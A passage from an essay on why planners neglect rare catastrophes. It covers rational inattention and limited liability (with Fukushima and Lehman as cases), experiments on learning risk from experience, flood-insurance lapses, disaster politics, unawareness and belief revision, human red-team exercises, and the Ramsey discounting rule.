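| 6 bits | 1 | 0.51 | 0.00049 | 0.49 |
| 8 bits | 1 | 1.51 | 0.00012 | 0.12 |
| 6 bits | 999 | 3 | 0.0156 | 15.6 |

When the stakes are equal, the planner gives the rare event no attention until capacity passes about 5 bits. At 4 bits, the expected loss if the event occurs is 256 times the loss in normal times. This ratio is below 999 only because attention to normal times still reduces overall expected loss more than attention to the rare event would. Above about 5 bits, the planner divides each extra bit equally between the two states.

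In the last row, the planner splits attention evenly only once mistakes in the rare event are 999 times as harmful as those in the ordinary state. Even then, the expected loss in the rare event is 999 times larger than in the ordinary one. The planner prepares more when the stakes are higher, but as long as both states get some attention, the ratio of losses depends only on the odds. A company's good record on ordinary days is therefore little evidence that it would cope with a disaster.

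This neglect is sensible within the model. For the six-bit planner with equal stakes, giving each state 3 bits would make the average loss about 16 times higher, while ignoring the rare event altogether would raise it by only 26 percent. A rule of thumb such as "don't worry about 1-in-1,000 events" therefore adds little to this planner's loss.

Whether limited attention leaves rare events unprepared for depends on how much effort it takes to prepare for something unlikely. Sundaresan (2022), in *Emergency Preparation and Uncertainty Persistence*, notes that in standard models of inattention, learning about an outcome takes less effort the less likely it is, so people end up equally well informed whatever happens. In Sundaresan's model, a given amount of preparation instead takes the same effort for every outcome. That seems right for an emergency manual, since a page takes just as long to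 prepare when it is unlikely to be used.

A second, more doubtful assumption is that people can do the same amount of extra thinking in both states once they know which one has occurred. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that extra thinking changes the division of attention little because they make this assumption. In practice, staff correct an ordinary procedure each time they use it, while an emergency may be over before anyone has learned much. Suppose staff learn 2 bits about normal times from routine work and nothing during an emergency. The six-bit planner with equal stakes should then give the rare event 1.5 bits of advance thought, three times as much as before. Much of the advance planning that organisations do for ordinary days may therefore be less useful than it looks.

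### Planners who do not bear the whole loss

The discussion so far has assumed that the planner bears every loss in full. A manager can lose a job, a reputation and some savings, but rarely anything close to the cost of a ruined town. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt represent this limited liability as a floor under the planner's payoff. They prove that, as long as the protection is not too generous, the floor reduces attention to the rare event even when the floor is the same in normal times. Plans for the rare event are worse, so the planner's payoff reaches the floor more often there, and the benefit of thinking harder goes mostly to other people.

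In the six-bit example with equal stakes, suppose the manager's own loss is capped at 1.56, on a scale where the expected loss with no preparation is 1. With half a bit of preparation, the true loss would exceed the cap in about 7.5 percent of rare events and almost never in normal times. The manager's best choice is then to cut attention to the rare event from 0.51 bits to 0.22, which raises the expected loss to everyone when the event happens from 0.49 to 0.73.

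The wish to act as others do has a similar effect. For a bank that would rather fail alongside others than alone, the best action may be a weighted average of the action that fits the facts and what everyone else is doing. If nobody has studied the rare event, other people's plans do not respond to the facts about it, so each planner gains less from knowing those facts. If the two parts of the average have equal weight, the six-bit planner's attention to the rare event drops from 0.51 bits to 0.02.

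Whether society should want more preparation depends on which of these causes is at work. When the cause is limited liability and society still bears the losses above the cap, a social planner with the same mental limits would shift attention towards the rare event. The answer is less clear when the cause is copying. When more people study a state, their actions follow the facts more closely, which can benefit everyone but also makes those actions harder for others to match. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt find that either effect can be larger, so the wish to conform does not by itself show that people prepare too little.

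They advise that whoever would bear the loss should demand a plan. Shareholders can require managers to prepare for severe stress, and governments can require banks to write "living wills" for their own orderly failure, as the American Dodd-Frank Act does. Similarly, regulators make airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, although many will never have one in service.

### The missing page at Fukushima

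After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 cut the power at Fukushima Daiichi, the fuel in reactor Unit 1 overheated, and steam and hydrogen built up. After consulting TEPCO officials in Tokyo and the prime minister, the workers decided to vent the reactor. According to Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, the workers opened the emergency manual, found no instructions for venting without electricity, and spent the night improvising. At about 2:30 the next afternoon they confirmed that the pressure was falling, but shortly afterwards a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building.

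This looks like the case in the table where the rare event gets no thought. TEPCO did not reject the options as too expensive after studying them, and writing the missing page would have taken thought but almost no money. An aide to the prime minister called TEPCO "a company for stable times". Maćkowiak and Wiederholt attribute the lack of preparation to the low probability of the event, the limited liability of TEPCO's officials and the small overlap between running a reactor and handling an emergency at one.

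Skill at ordinary work could in principle carry over to emergencies, but how much depends on the correlation between the best actions in normal times and in emergencies. If the correlation is 0.5, even perfect knowledge of the best action in normal times removes only a quarter of the variance about the best action in an emergency. At a correlation of 0.9, it would remove 81 percent. Experience at running a plant is little help unless emergencies closely resemble ordinary days.

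Even if the chance of losing all power was 1 in 10,000 a year, a planner who counted every loss would give that event as much attention as an ordinary day if an error during it did about 10,000 times as much harm. A meltdown that forces tens of thousands of people from their homes probably does that much harm. Having no plan for a total power loss is therefore hard to justify by the low odds alone, and limited liability must explain much of it. The 13 trillion yen award against former executives, later overturned, was far more than any of them could have paid.

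Relying on official guidance probably played a part too. In 1990 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission advised that operators need not consider a long loss of all power, because they could expect to restore the supply. A company that trusted this guidance had little reason to study the problem itself.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt apply the same account to the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Market prices implied that the chance of default within a year was about 0.2 percent before August 2007 and 3 percent afterwards, so default was unlikely but plausible. American officials spent most of the final weekend trying to arrange a sale and very little of it planning what to do if no sale was possible. These cases illustrate the model but test it only weakly, because Maćkowiak and Wiederholt chose disasters in which people were unprepared. A fair test would also include rare events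 for which people had prepared well.

### What people learn from quiet years

The model assumes that planners know the odds. Most people judge risk at least partly from what has happened to them, so psychologists have compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on experience.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press showed a sample payoff. They could press each button as often as they liked before choosing one to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

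| Option chosen | Students who read the odds | Students who sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Certain loss of 3, over a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, over a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, over a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32, over a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The first row resembles insurance, with a small sure payment that prevents a rare large loss. Most of the students who read the odds paid, which fits the usual finding that people given stated odds choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. Most of those who sampled took the risk. People who learn by experience choose as if small probabilities were smaller than they are.

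The samplers pressed the buttons a median of 15 times per problem, and 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied. In the insurance problem, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Later draws also influenced choices more than earlier ones. Payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

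Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that almost all of the effect came from this bad luck in sampling. If 100 people each draw eight times from a gamble that pays out 2.5 percent of the time, about 82 will never see it pay. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen, and most choices then fitted the standard account, in which people overweight small probabilities. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds, and the estimates closely matched what the students had seen.

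*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), a much larger review, partly supports them. It analysed more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Choices from description and from experience differed by 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. Small samples were the largest cause, and in 36 percent of trials people never saw at least one possible outcome. But a gap remained even when the sampled frequencies closely matched the true ones, so sampling error does not fully explain it.

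The review found a gap of about 20 points when people chose between a risk and a sure thing, and the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it nearly vanished on one measure, and *Explaining Variation in the Description-Experience Gap* reports that it can even reverse. Buying protection usually means paying a sure cost to avoid a risk, so the 20-point figure is probably the better guide to disasters. However, the experiments used chances of 2.5 to 20 percent, so applying the results to 1-in-1,000 events involves some guesswork.

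Correcting people's beliefs may not be enough to change their choices. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation* reports that people can overestimate the probability of a rare event when asked and still choose as if it were less likely than it is. Accurate descriptions of the odds did not remove this pattern, but paying people for accurate estimates weakened it.

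### Insurance that people let lapse

Households at real risk behave more like the students who sampled, even when told the odds. The economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 homeowners in flood- and earthquake-prone areas for *Disaster Insurance Protection* (1978). Many were uninsured, although the federal government heavily subsidised flood cover. Kunreuther concluded that many people treat a risk below some threshold as if it were zero, much as the four-bit planner does.

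That threshold can be reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, showed that when learning about a risk takes time and effort, a person who believes the risk is small may do better not to look into it, even if the available insurance is a bargain. This is also rational neglect, but it results from the time and effort of finding information rather than from limited attention.

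Rational neglect explains less well what people do once they have insurance. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program*, examined all new federal flood policies from 2001 to 2009 and found that the median policy lasted only two to four years. Some owners moved house or needed the money. But owners who dropped their policies had already done most of the thinking needed to decide on insurance, and a few years without a flood are almost no reason to reverse that decision.

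In Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's example of learning, a few quiet years give little reason to lower the estimated risk of a flood. Someone begins with an estimate of 1 percent a year, held about as firmly as if it rested on a century of records. Three quiet years lower it to 0.97 percent, and a hundred lower it to 0.5 percent. A flood in the first year raises it to about 2 percent, and ten quiet years after that lower it only to 1.8 percent. A careful learner therefore becomes slightly complacent over a lifetime and stays alert for a long time after a disaster.

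Real households forget much faster. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Justin Gallagher (2014) found that the number of flood insurance policies in American communities rose by about 9 percent after a flood and returned to its earlier level within about a decade. Gallagher concluded that people either forgot past floods or lacked full information about them. New residents who never saw the flood would produce the same pattern. This matters for long-range planning because the share of a town's residents who remember a flood can shrink even if no individual forgets it.

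People who prepare may prepare for the wrong event. Robert Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Hurricane Risk Perception*, surveyed coastal residents as Hurricanes Isaac and Sandy approached the United States in 2012. Residents overestimated the chance of hurricane-force winds at their homes but underestimated the damage those winds could do, and they thought wind was a greater danger than water. Most were ready for a short, moderate windstorm of the kind they had likely seen before.

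In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Meyer and Kunreuther blame six biases for poor preparation, including tendencies to forget past disasters and to copy other people. They recommend designing protection around these biases, since people are unlikely to lose them. For example, with a flood insurance policy that runs for several years, the owner doesn't have to decide whether to renew after each dry year.

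### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

Governments could make up for households that neglect rare events, but politicians have limited attention too, and they give much of it to winning elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, but on average not for spending on preparedness, such as flood protection. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

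More than $7 of the $15 comes within a single election cycle, so even a voter who looked just four years ahead had good reason to reward the spending. Some of Healy and Malhotra's other explanations seem stronger than the idea that voters care only about the present. A relief payment goes to a particular person, who notices it. Flood protection is spread across a whole community, and to give credit for the damage it prevents, a voter would have to imagine the flood that would have happened without it.

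Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not value prevention. They point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and did not ask people what they wanted. In their own national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and kept that preference when it meant higher taxes or cuts to other programmes. The samples were not random, and people may support prevention more readily in a survey than when they vote, so Gilens and colleagues also checked ballot measures on disaster prevention. These passed as often as other measures.

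The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief follows a disaster already in the news, while work on a drain or a levee attracts little coverage. Politicians may also misjudge voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe the public cares more about disaster relief than about preparedness. If that is the main problem, publicising prevention could change how politicians behave without changing what voters value.

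Prevention would still be at a disadvantage. Gilens and colleagues cite estimates that the federal government spends between two and fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention. A mayor who builds good flood defences will probably leave office before a flood tests them, and if they work, the flood will seem minor.

### When neglect is a mistake, and whose mistake it is

A planner who knows the odds of a rare event and would bear the whole loss can still reasonably leave it unprepared for if they have more urgent things to think about. Repeating the probability to this person will do little, because they already know it. It would help more to make preparation easier, for example by supplying a ready-made checklist.

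Other cases are plainly errors in reading the evidence, as when a homeowner drops flood insurance because three years have been dry, or a resident prepares for wind when water is the greater danger. Better information may help. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people saw more danger in a flood risk stated over thirty years than in the same risk stated for one year.

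A manager protected by limited liability may see the risk clearly and still not prepare for it. Planners who will be dead when a loss arrives are in the position of a manager whose liability is capped at zero. They may care about their successors, but they will bear none of the loss themselves.

In the six-bit model, suppose an error in a 1-in-1,000 event causes 999 times as much loss as an error in normal times, but 99 percent of that loss falls on people not yet born. A planner who counts everyone gives the event 3 bits of attention, while one who counts only the living gives it 1.3, which raises the expected loss if the event happens from 15.6 to 156. The living gain a little because their losses in normal times fall from 0.0156 to 0.0016, but the expected loss to everyone, averaged over both states, is about five times higher.

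People can reasonably neglect a rare risk to save time when they would bear the loss themselves. Rational neglect is much harder to justify when one generation saves the time and another bears the loss, even if every planner has the odds exactly right.

Future generations also lack the usual remedy for limited liability. Shareholders can order managers to write a plan, but people who do not yet exist can't instruct anyone or vote them out. Constantino and Weber (2021), in *Decision-making under the deep uncertainty of climate change*, describe attempts to protect their interests, such as public guardians who speak for the future and rules that make governments give it more weight, but note that these are still rare.

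A guardian would also have limited attention, and every bit given to the distant future would be taken from present needs. That trade is clearly worthwhile in the six-bit example, but only because the example supplies the event's probability and the damage it would do. A real guardian would have to argue for both from records as sparse as those of great wars and tsunamis, against officials who can point to this year's problems.

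## Contingencies that planners have not conceived

Even a guardian with unlimited attention could consider only events that somebody had thought of. In the 1920s Australia had to decide whether to release a moth that might eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, reduces the problem to two possibilities: the moth eats the cactus, or it doesn't and the effort is wasted. A planner could assign probabilities to both and choose without considering that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The moth destroyed the cactus, and the release turned out well. But the cane toad, which Australia's sugar industry imported in 1935 to eat beetles, became one of the country's worst pests.

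In *Unawareness*, Schipper (2014) describes being unaware of a possibility as never having conceived of it, rather than lacking information about it. A planner who doubts that a flood will come can look for evidence, buy insurance or make a bet, but one who has never thought of floods can do none of these. Nor has that planner judged floods unlikely, because even giving an event a probability of zero requires having thought of it.

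Planners can be unaware of a possibility that other people already know about. Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account at that moment, without further evidence or reflection. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, scientists had already described the greenhouse effect, but it played no part in the decision. The planners could in principle have learned about it from someone else, which is impossible when nobody has had the idea.

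### Why standard theory needs the whole list

The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954. A person chooses among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. If the person's preferences are consistent in certain ways, they behave as though they assign a probability to every state and choose the act with the best average result. The probabilities of the listed states add up to 1, so a state missing from the list gets no probability.

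A complete list of states grows quickly, because each state must specify what every act would lead to. If a town can build a wall or move its houses, and either choice can leave it safe or flooded, there are four states. In one of them, the wall would work and moving would not. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020), in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, give the general formula of n^m states for m acts and n consequences. Ten acts with five consequences give 5^10, or 9,765,625, states. Adding an eleventh act raises that to 48,828,125, while adding a sixth consequence instead raises it to 60,466,176. Savage's chooser must also be able to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states. With ten acts and five consequences, the number of assignments has about 6.8 million digits.

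Savage compared his decision theory to the proverb "Look before you leap" and the alternative to crossing a bridge when you come to it. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), his son quotes him as writing that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" on the first principle. Savage confined the theory to what he called small worlds, and Binmore reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that he called applying it elsewhere "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous".

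Binmore explains the restriction by describing what Savage expected people to do before using the theory. They should make snap judgements, imagine all the information they might later receive, check whether their judgements would still be consistent, and revise them until they were. Savage did this himself when the French economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a puzzle about gambles were inconsistent. Only someone who can foresee every piece of information can complete this process. Binmore argues that in a large world, a surprise can reasonably lead someone to reconsider everything, including which of two possibilities they had already considered is more likely.

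Planners keep their list of possible states of the world short by grouping them, so that "flood" covers thousands of states. But a hazard that nobody has thought of may not belong to any of these groups.

### Why doubt cannot stand in for unawareness

One might still hope to treat unawareness as an extreme form of doubt about a standard list of states. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that this does not work. They start from conditions that seem to follow from the meaning of the word:

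- Someone unaware of tsunamis does not know that a tsunami is coming, and does not know that they don't know it.
- Nobody can know that they are unaware of tsunamis in particular, because having that thought would make them aware.
- Someone unaware of tsunamis is also unaware of being unaware of them.

The usual models add that people know anything that is true in every state on the list.

Suppose a planner is unaware of tsunamis, and let N be the statement "the planner does not know that they are unaware of tsunamis". N is true in every state, because nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, so the planner must know N. But the planner is also unaware of their own unawareness, and people who are unaware of something do not know that they don't know it. So the planner does not know N. This contradiction means that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. If the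 models assume only that people know whatever follows from what they know, then anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing at all.

Reasoning with the full list of states requires understanding the list. Dekel and colleagues mention that the economist Oliver Hart, known for his work on contracts that leave possibilities out, bought a house without foreseeing that city rules would forbid the driveway he wanted. It had not occurred to him to ask whether the rules allowed it. Some philosophers dispute how much Dekel and colleagues' proof shows and think that standard models can represent certain kinds of unawareness.

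Schipper surveys models that avoid the contradiction by giving each person a different, shorter list of possibilities. In one example, a firm's shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit could lower their value by $20, and a potential buyer knows that an invention could raise it by $20. The owner has not conceived of the invention, nor the buyer of the lawsuit. An outsider would list four combinations of lawsuit and invention, but the owner and the buyer can each list only two outcomes.

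### Making room for a new hazard

When someone conceives of a possibility that planners had missed, the planners must revise their existing probabilities to include it. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider three kinds of discovery. People may discover a new consequence, as Europeans did with syphilis, or a new act, such as starting a nuclear chain reaction. They may also discover that an act they already knew about can lead to a consequence they already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes that spread yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, so a longer list of hazards would not have helped them.

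In ordinary Bayesian updating, people eliminate the states that the evidence excludes and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, scales down the probabilities of the old states to make room for new ones, keeping the ratio between any two old probabilities the same. The rule rests on the assumption that a discovery does not change how someone would rank two plans that differ only in the old states.

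Suppose a town assigns probability 0.02 to a flood next year, 0.08 to a drought and 0.90 to neither, ignoring the chance of both. It then learns that toxic algae could make its reservoir unusable, and assigns that a probability of 0.10. This leaves 0.90 for the three original outcomes, so the town multiplies each of their probabilities by 0.90. Flood falls to 0.018, drought to 0.072 and neither to 0.81, which keeps drought four times as likely as flood.

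The theory does not supply the 0.10, and the town could assign algae 0.01 or 0.50 and still follow the rule. At 0.10, algae are more than five times as likely as a flood, and at 0.01 they are about half as likely, so the town's priorities depend almost entirely on this choice. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply its starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the logic, but in practice a planner usually has some record to support the odds of a flood and much less for a hazard discovered last week.

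A single probability for the new hazard may not determine the probabilities of all the new states, since each state specifies the result of every act. Chakravarty and colleagues derive the missing probabilities by assuming that the results of different acts are statistically independent. That assumption may suit unrelated products awaiting a safety regulator's approval, but it is a poor fit for a town comparing a wall, a barrier and a line of dunes, because the same storm would test all three.

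The answer also depends on what the town meant by "neither". If it meant an ordinary year, algae are a new state and the calculation above is right. If it meant anything other than a flood or a drought, "neither" already included algae. The town should then split the 0.90 into 0.80 for an ordinary year and 0.10 for algae, and leave flood at 0.02 and drought at 0.08. Planners who have never thought about algae have had no reason to decide which they meant.

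### When a discovery should change the old odds

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship, although you were aware of both possibilities from the start. Similarly, thinking of special relativity changed physicists' confidence in older claims about the speed of light.

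The same could happen in the town. Suppose the drought figure comes from council minutes that record when the reservoir was out of use, and everyone had assumed dry weather was the cause. Once planners know about algae, they may conclude that algae caused half of those closures. The drought figure then falls to 0.04, which makes drought twice as likely as flood instead of four times as likely.

| | Before | Algae as a new state | Algae split from "neither" | Half the old "droughts" were algae |
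|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Drought | 0.08 | 0.072 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Algae | – | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

In the last column, the old records also provide a probability for the new hazard, which is possible only if the hazard has happened before and someone mistook it for something else.

One reply from defenders of the rule is that "an affair" means something different once people consider surprise parties, so the old and new odds concern different claims. Steele and Stefánsson find this contrived. It would also make the rule nearly useless, because planners want to know what happens to the odds of drought as they have always understood it.

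A better reply is that people first make room for the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something that changes those ratios. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) models growing awareness in this way, so the final ratios can differ from the old ones even though the person followed the rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages, but argues that philosophers first need a theory of how the list of possibilities changes. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second stage to cause a change of mind. That seems right about the surprise party, where the suggestion alone changes the person's mind, but less convincing for the town, where someone has to go back and read the minutes. In both cases, though, a person who stops after rescaling gets the wrong answer.

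Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since relaxed the rule in *Reverse Bayesianism*. They describe an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him an even chance of competing next month. He then discovers that it is addictive, that it could end his career, and that taking it would rule out competing next month. In the revised theory a discovery can eliminate old states, as it does for the athlete, and the ratios hold only among the states that remain. The revision does not cover the town, where drought becomes less likely but not impossible.

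People may also raise a new possibility for their own reasons. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that rescaling beliefs in the usual way may then conflict with the other side's incentives. If the town hears about algae from a company that sells water filters, it should ask what the company would gain and which hazards the company left out.

### Expecting to be surprised

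Planners cannot name what they are unaware of, but they can suspect that something is missing. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome called "none of the above" and give it a probability and a value. The value reflects how much someone fears or welcomes the unknown. In their example, a patient compares an old medicine with a new one, and each can lead to success, failure or none of the above. This gives nine states, and the patient can fully describe only the four in which neither medicine leads to "none of the above".

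Suppose an old medicine succeeds 60 percent of the time and fails 40 percent. A new one succeeds 70 percent of the time, fails 20 percent and has an effect nobody has imagined 10 percent. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unimagined effect u, the old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one 0.7 + 0.1u. The new medicine is better unless u is −1 or lower, meaning that the unimagined effect is at least as far below failure as failure is below success. That assumption may be too pessimistic for a pill, but it may be reasonable for an untested way of cooling the planet, since an unimagined side effect could be much worse than failing to cool it.

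In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson point out that people learn which situations tend to surprise them. They give the example of reflecting sunlight to reduce warming, where even supporters admit they cannot predict all the consequences. A planner can reasonably assign a higher probability to unforeseen outcomes in that case than for a sea wall of a familiar design.

Planners can also estimate that share from experience, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a region has recorded 200 emergencies, and six of them were the only one of their kind, about 3 percent of future emergencies should be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that emergencies keep arising in the same way, and it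 depends on how finely officials sort them. It does not measure how severe the new ones will be, which matters more if a few events cause most of the harm.

Some discoveries show that there is more left to discover. Karni and Vierø contrast the mapping of the Earth, which left fewer places unexplored, with the discovery of DNA's structure, which opened up questions that nobody had been able to ask. A town that finds it has overlooked algae for fifty years has some reason to suspect that it has overlooked other things, and could reasonably raise the probability it assigns to "none of the above".

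### Popper on knowledge that does not exist yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that some of this ignorance cannot be removed. He was criticizing the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that people could discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. Popper reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

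The premise about knowledge is strongest for ideas that nobody has had yet, because anyone who could predict the full content of a discovery would already have made it. Popper also claimed to have proved that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. But planners can often foresee that a question will be answered without knowing the answer, or assign probabilities to answers that people have already proposed.

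Popper's argument also allows one group to predict that another will learn what the first already knows. After 1945 many American physicists expected the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb within about five years, and it took four. The nuclear proliferation forecasters whom Tetlock scored had the same advantage, because the countries on their list needed knowledge that others had held for decades. Border changes and secessions depended much less on new knowledge, yet forecasts of them were worse. Popper's argument therefore cannot explain most errors in long-range political forecasts.

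How much Popper's argument rules out depends on how far future knowledge could affect the thing being forecast. Engineers who bury nuclear waste can calculate how radioactive it will be in ten thousand years, since no discovery will change how fast plutonium decays underground. They cannot calculate whether people will by then have a use for the waste, have a cheap way to destroy it, or even know what it is. Popper accepted predictions of what would happen under stated conditions, but he ruled out unconditional forecasts of anything that future ideas could change, which for later generations includes their energy, medicine and weapons.

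### Scenario exercises and red teams

Popper's limit applies to ideas that nobody has had. Somebody else has already thought of many of the possibilities that planners miss, and organisations have tried various ways to collect them. In a scenario exercise, participants work through detailed stories of how the future might unfold. A red team takes the part of an opponent or critic and looks for ways to make a plan fail. The 9/11 Commission wanted work of roughly this kind to be routine.

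In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed one group of people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and showed another group the same diagram without three of the main causes. The first group put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems" and 39 percent under those three causes. The second group should therefore have put about 47 percent under "all other problems", but put only 14 percent there. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing. A planner's feeling that a list of contingencies is nearly complete is therefore poor evidence that it is.

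The best-known success of scenario planning comes from the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s, a team under Pierre Wack presented managers with scenarios in which oil producers restricted supply and prices jumped, as they did in 1973. Wack's own account is the main source, and people remember the case because the scenario came true. Producers' growing power was already public knowledge, so the team's achievement was to make managers take a known possibility seriously.

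Scenarios can also distort judgement. When Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for his 2005 book, they gave so much probability to each one that the total exceeded 100 percent. The most open-minded experts were the most affected. A vivid story makes its events seem more likely, but people don't lower their estimates for the alternatives enough to compensate. Planners can use scenarios to identify more contingencies, but they should be wary of using them to estimate probabilities.

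Red teams are useful because they try to surprise the planners. In Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, then used missiles and small boats to sink 16 ships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. They did this partly because thousands of troops were waiting to continue the exercise, but it shows how easily an organisation can discard the results of its own test.

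These stories cannot show how often such exercises reveal something new. To find out, an organisation would have to list its hazards before and after the exercise, compare the lists, and then wait to see which emergencies occurred. The example of the firm's owner and buyer suggests that the exercise should include people who would list different hazards. It also suggests that some of them may withhold what they know, as the owner has good reason to do with the lawsuit.

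In 2016 British officials held one exercise on pandemic influenza and another on MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants in the MERS exercise asked for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation for people exposed to the virus. Officials had considered a dangerous coronavirus four years before Covid-19 arrived, but the public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the United Kingdom had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its plans were built around influenza.

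## Whether later generations will be better or worse off

Even planners who had thought of every hazard would have to decide how much to spend on people living a century from now. Most economic advice on that question is based on the expectation that those people will be richer than the people paying. If they are, a higher sea wall transfers money from poorer people to richer ones, but if a catastrophe leaves later generations poorer, the wall helps people who need the money more than those who paid for it.

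### The Ramsey rule

Even a modest discount rate gives benefits in the far future almost no weight today. Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, calculates that at 5 percent a year, a benefit of $100 in a century is worth 76 cents today. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, calculate how much a dollar invested now must return to be worthwhile. Over 100 years, it must return $4.02 at a rate of 1.4 percent and $14.36 at 2.7 percent. Over 500 years, it must return $1,044 and about $610,000, respectively.

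Gollier illustrates the usual reason for discounting with two people, John and Croesus, who consumes twice as much as John. A policy would take one dollar from John and give Croesus several. Using estimates of how much people dislike inequality, Gollier concludes that people who did not know which of the two they would be would accept the policy only if Croesus gained at least four dollars. In an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, consumption doubles in 35 years, so a person living now is in John's position and a person living 35 years later is in Croesus's. A dollar invested today should therefore become at least four dollars in 35 years, which takes a return of 4 percent a year.

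The Ramsey rule, which goes back to a 1928 paper by the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, turns this reasoning into a formula for the discount rate r:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. Inequality aversion, η, sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When η is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Pure time preference, δ, reduces the weight of later people's well-being simply because they live later. If δ is zero, η is 2 and g is 2 percent, the discount rate is 4 percent.

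Ramsey thought any δ above zero "ethically indefensible". Dasgupta (2008) points out in *Discounting climate change* that a δ of 2 percent gives the well-being of the next generation, 35 years on, half the weight of the present one's. The American economist William Nordhaus used 3 percent because he wanted figures consistent with the interest rates and savings that people choose. Dasgupta respects this consistency but thinks the approach fails for climate change, since private returns leave out the harm that emissions do to others. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used 0.1 percent. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3 percent, Stern's discount rate was 1.4 percent. Nordhaus's δ would have raised it to 4.3 percent, making the present value of a loss a century away 17 times smaller. Economists could therefore accept the same climate science and growth forecast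 and still disagree about how much to spend now.

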